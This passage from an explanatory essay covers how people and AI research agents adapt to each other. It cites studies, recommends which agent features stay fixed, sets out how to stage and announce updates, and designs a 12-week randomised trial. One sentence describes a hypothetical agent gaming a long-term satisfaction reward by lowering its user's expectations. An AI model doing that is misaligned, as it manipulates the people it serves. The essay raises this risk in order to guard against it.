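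*Co-Alignment* (2025) turns the idea into a training method called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment. It limits how far each side's behaviour may shift, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In the toy model, this would be like capping *a* and *b*. The method improved the partners' combined performance by 46% and made them 23% more robust in unfamiliar conditions.

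However, both partners were computer programs, one standing in for the human. A researcher can limit how fast a simulated person changes, but not how fast a real one does. With real users, a developer could at most limit the system and watch for signs that people are changing too fast or in ways they wouldn't choose. *Co-Alignment* acknowledges that a mathematical budget doesn't settle how much influence an AI should have over people's thinking.

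*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) argues that developers should optimise the behaviour of person and AI together over a sequence of interactions, instead of training models on fixed preferences. This would suit research, where an early question may prove useful only weeks later. But if an agent's reward depends on how satisfied its user is over six months, the agent could increase its reward by teaching the user to expect less. Any measure of long-term success should therefore include something that the agent can't influence by changing its user's mind, such as the fraud detector's accuracy on new payments.

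Long-term evidence is scarce, and most of what researchers know about adaptation comes from first encounters. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a September 2026 review by Moghaddam and Alipour, covered 50 works on the subject. Only seven involved adaptation on both sides, 20 involved one side, and 23 involved none. Just 11 observed people for more than a single episode. The review aimed to cover the range of methods rather than every publication, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field.

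### What to keep fixed and who should change first

These results suggest that some parts of a research agent should not adapt: the log format, the meaning of commands, the permissions, the data held back for testing, and the place where the panel shows spending and failed runs. Users need these to stay the same so they can notice when something else has changed. Fixed test data also guard against the user and the system agreeing on something wrong, because neither can improve the score by lowering its standards.

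The system should stay the same for a new user's first few weeks, while they learn how it works. Mackay's findings support this order, since people's early customisations reflect what they knew least about. The agent can record preferences during that time and ask about them later. An experienced data scientist who moves to a new agent already has well-founded habits, so it would make sense for the agent to adapt first, perhaps by importing their old settings. If the agent has strong evidence for a better method, it can propose that method, as the robot did, and give way if the user declines.

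After that, the person and the system should take turns adapting where possible. The agent could save up its changes and make them every two weeks, no more than two or three at a time. In the toy model, this sets *b* to zero in most rounds, so the person's corrections don't overlap with the system's. But the agent then keeps making a known mistake for up to two weeks. User instructions and corrections to anything dangerous should therefore take effect immediately, and only the agent's own inferences should wait.

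A notice of a change should be specific enough to act on. "We've improved fraud detection" does not help someone decide which payments to check. A better notice would be: "From Monday, the detector will catch more fraud on foreign cards. It will miss some small repeated payments that it used to catch. Here are 20 examples." The examples should come from the compatibility table, especially the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Users can then change their habits before the errors reach them.

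An update becomes harder to reverse as users adapt to it. If the bank restores the old detector after two days, its staff can carry on as before. After three months, they will have learned the new detector's weaknesses, so going back would be another incompatible update. Colleagues may also have copied settings or briefs that depend on the new version, as the Athena staff copied customisation files. A team should therefore test an update on recent work before anyone relies on it, keep the old version running beside it for about two weeks, and decide by a set date whether to keep or reverse it.

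### A test lasting weeks

Whether adaptation on both sides is worth the trouble is an open question, and a randomised trial could answer it. Participants would be data scientists who had never used the agent. Each would work with it for 12 weeks and complete one small prediction project a week, and the trial would assign them at random to four groups:

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed system** | The agent stays the same, and users learn only by using it | The agent stays the same, and users learn where it tends to fail |
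| **Adaptive system** | The agent learns each user's preferences | The agent learns, and users learn where it tends to fail |

People adapt to any system they use for 12 weeks, so even the group with no training and a fixed system would show some learning. To make the comparison fair, groups without training should spend the same number of hours practising with the agent. All four groups should use the same underlying model, because an ordinary product update could have a larger effect than the ones being measured.

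About a third of the projects would contain a planted fault, such as a data column that reveals the value the model is meant to predict. The main measures would be the finished models' accuracy on data that neither user nor agent had seen, the share of planted faults that users caught, and the total hours people spent, including training.

Comparing the four groups can show whether the two kinds of adaptation help or hinder each other. Suppose users catch 40% of faults with neither training nor an adaptive system, 50% with training alone and 48% with an adaptive system alone. If the benefits added up, users with both would catch 58%. A result of 52% would mean the benefits overlap or the two adaptations interfere with each other, and 65% would mean each makes the other more useful.

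Because participants' goals will shift during the trial, they should write down their aim before each project, then judge the result as soon as they see it and again two weeks later. Graders could then score each model against both the original aim and the revised one. In week 9, every group would receive the same update, with a known compatibility score, and the researchers would measure how many projects people needed to recover from it.

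It would still be difficult to separate what the person had learned from what the system had learned. *The Effect of Co-adaptive Learning & Feedback in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) raises this problem for any experiment in which the two are coupled. To help separate the two, some experienced users could work with a fresh copy of the agent in the final week, while some adapted agents worked with new users. If the experienced users still did well, most of the gain came from what they had learned. If performance collapsed in both cases, the gain depended on the particular pairing, and the company would lose it whenever an employee left or the agent's memory was wiped.

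The main obstacle is the number of people the trial needs. With one overall score per person, about 32 people in each of the four groups would usually be enough to detect an average benefit of half a standard deviation from training or from an adaptive system. Detecting an interaction of the same size between the two takes four times as many people, or about 512 in total. Measuring each person repeatedly would reduce this number somewhat. An AI company that already has hundreds of researchers using the same agent could run the trial on its own staff, while a smaller organisation would have to test training and adaptation separately.
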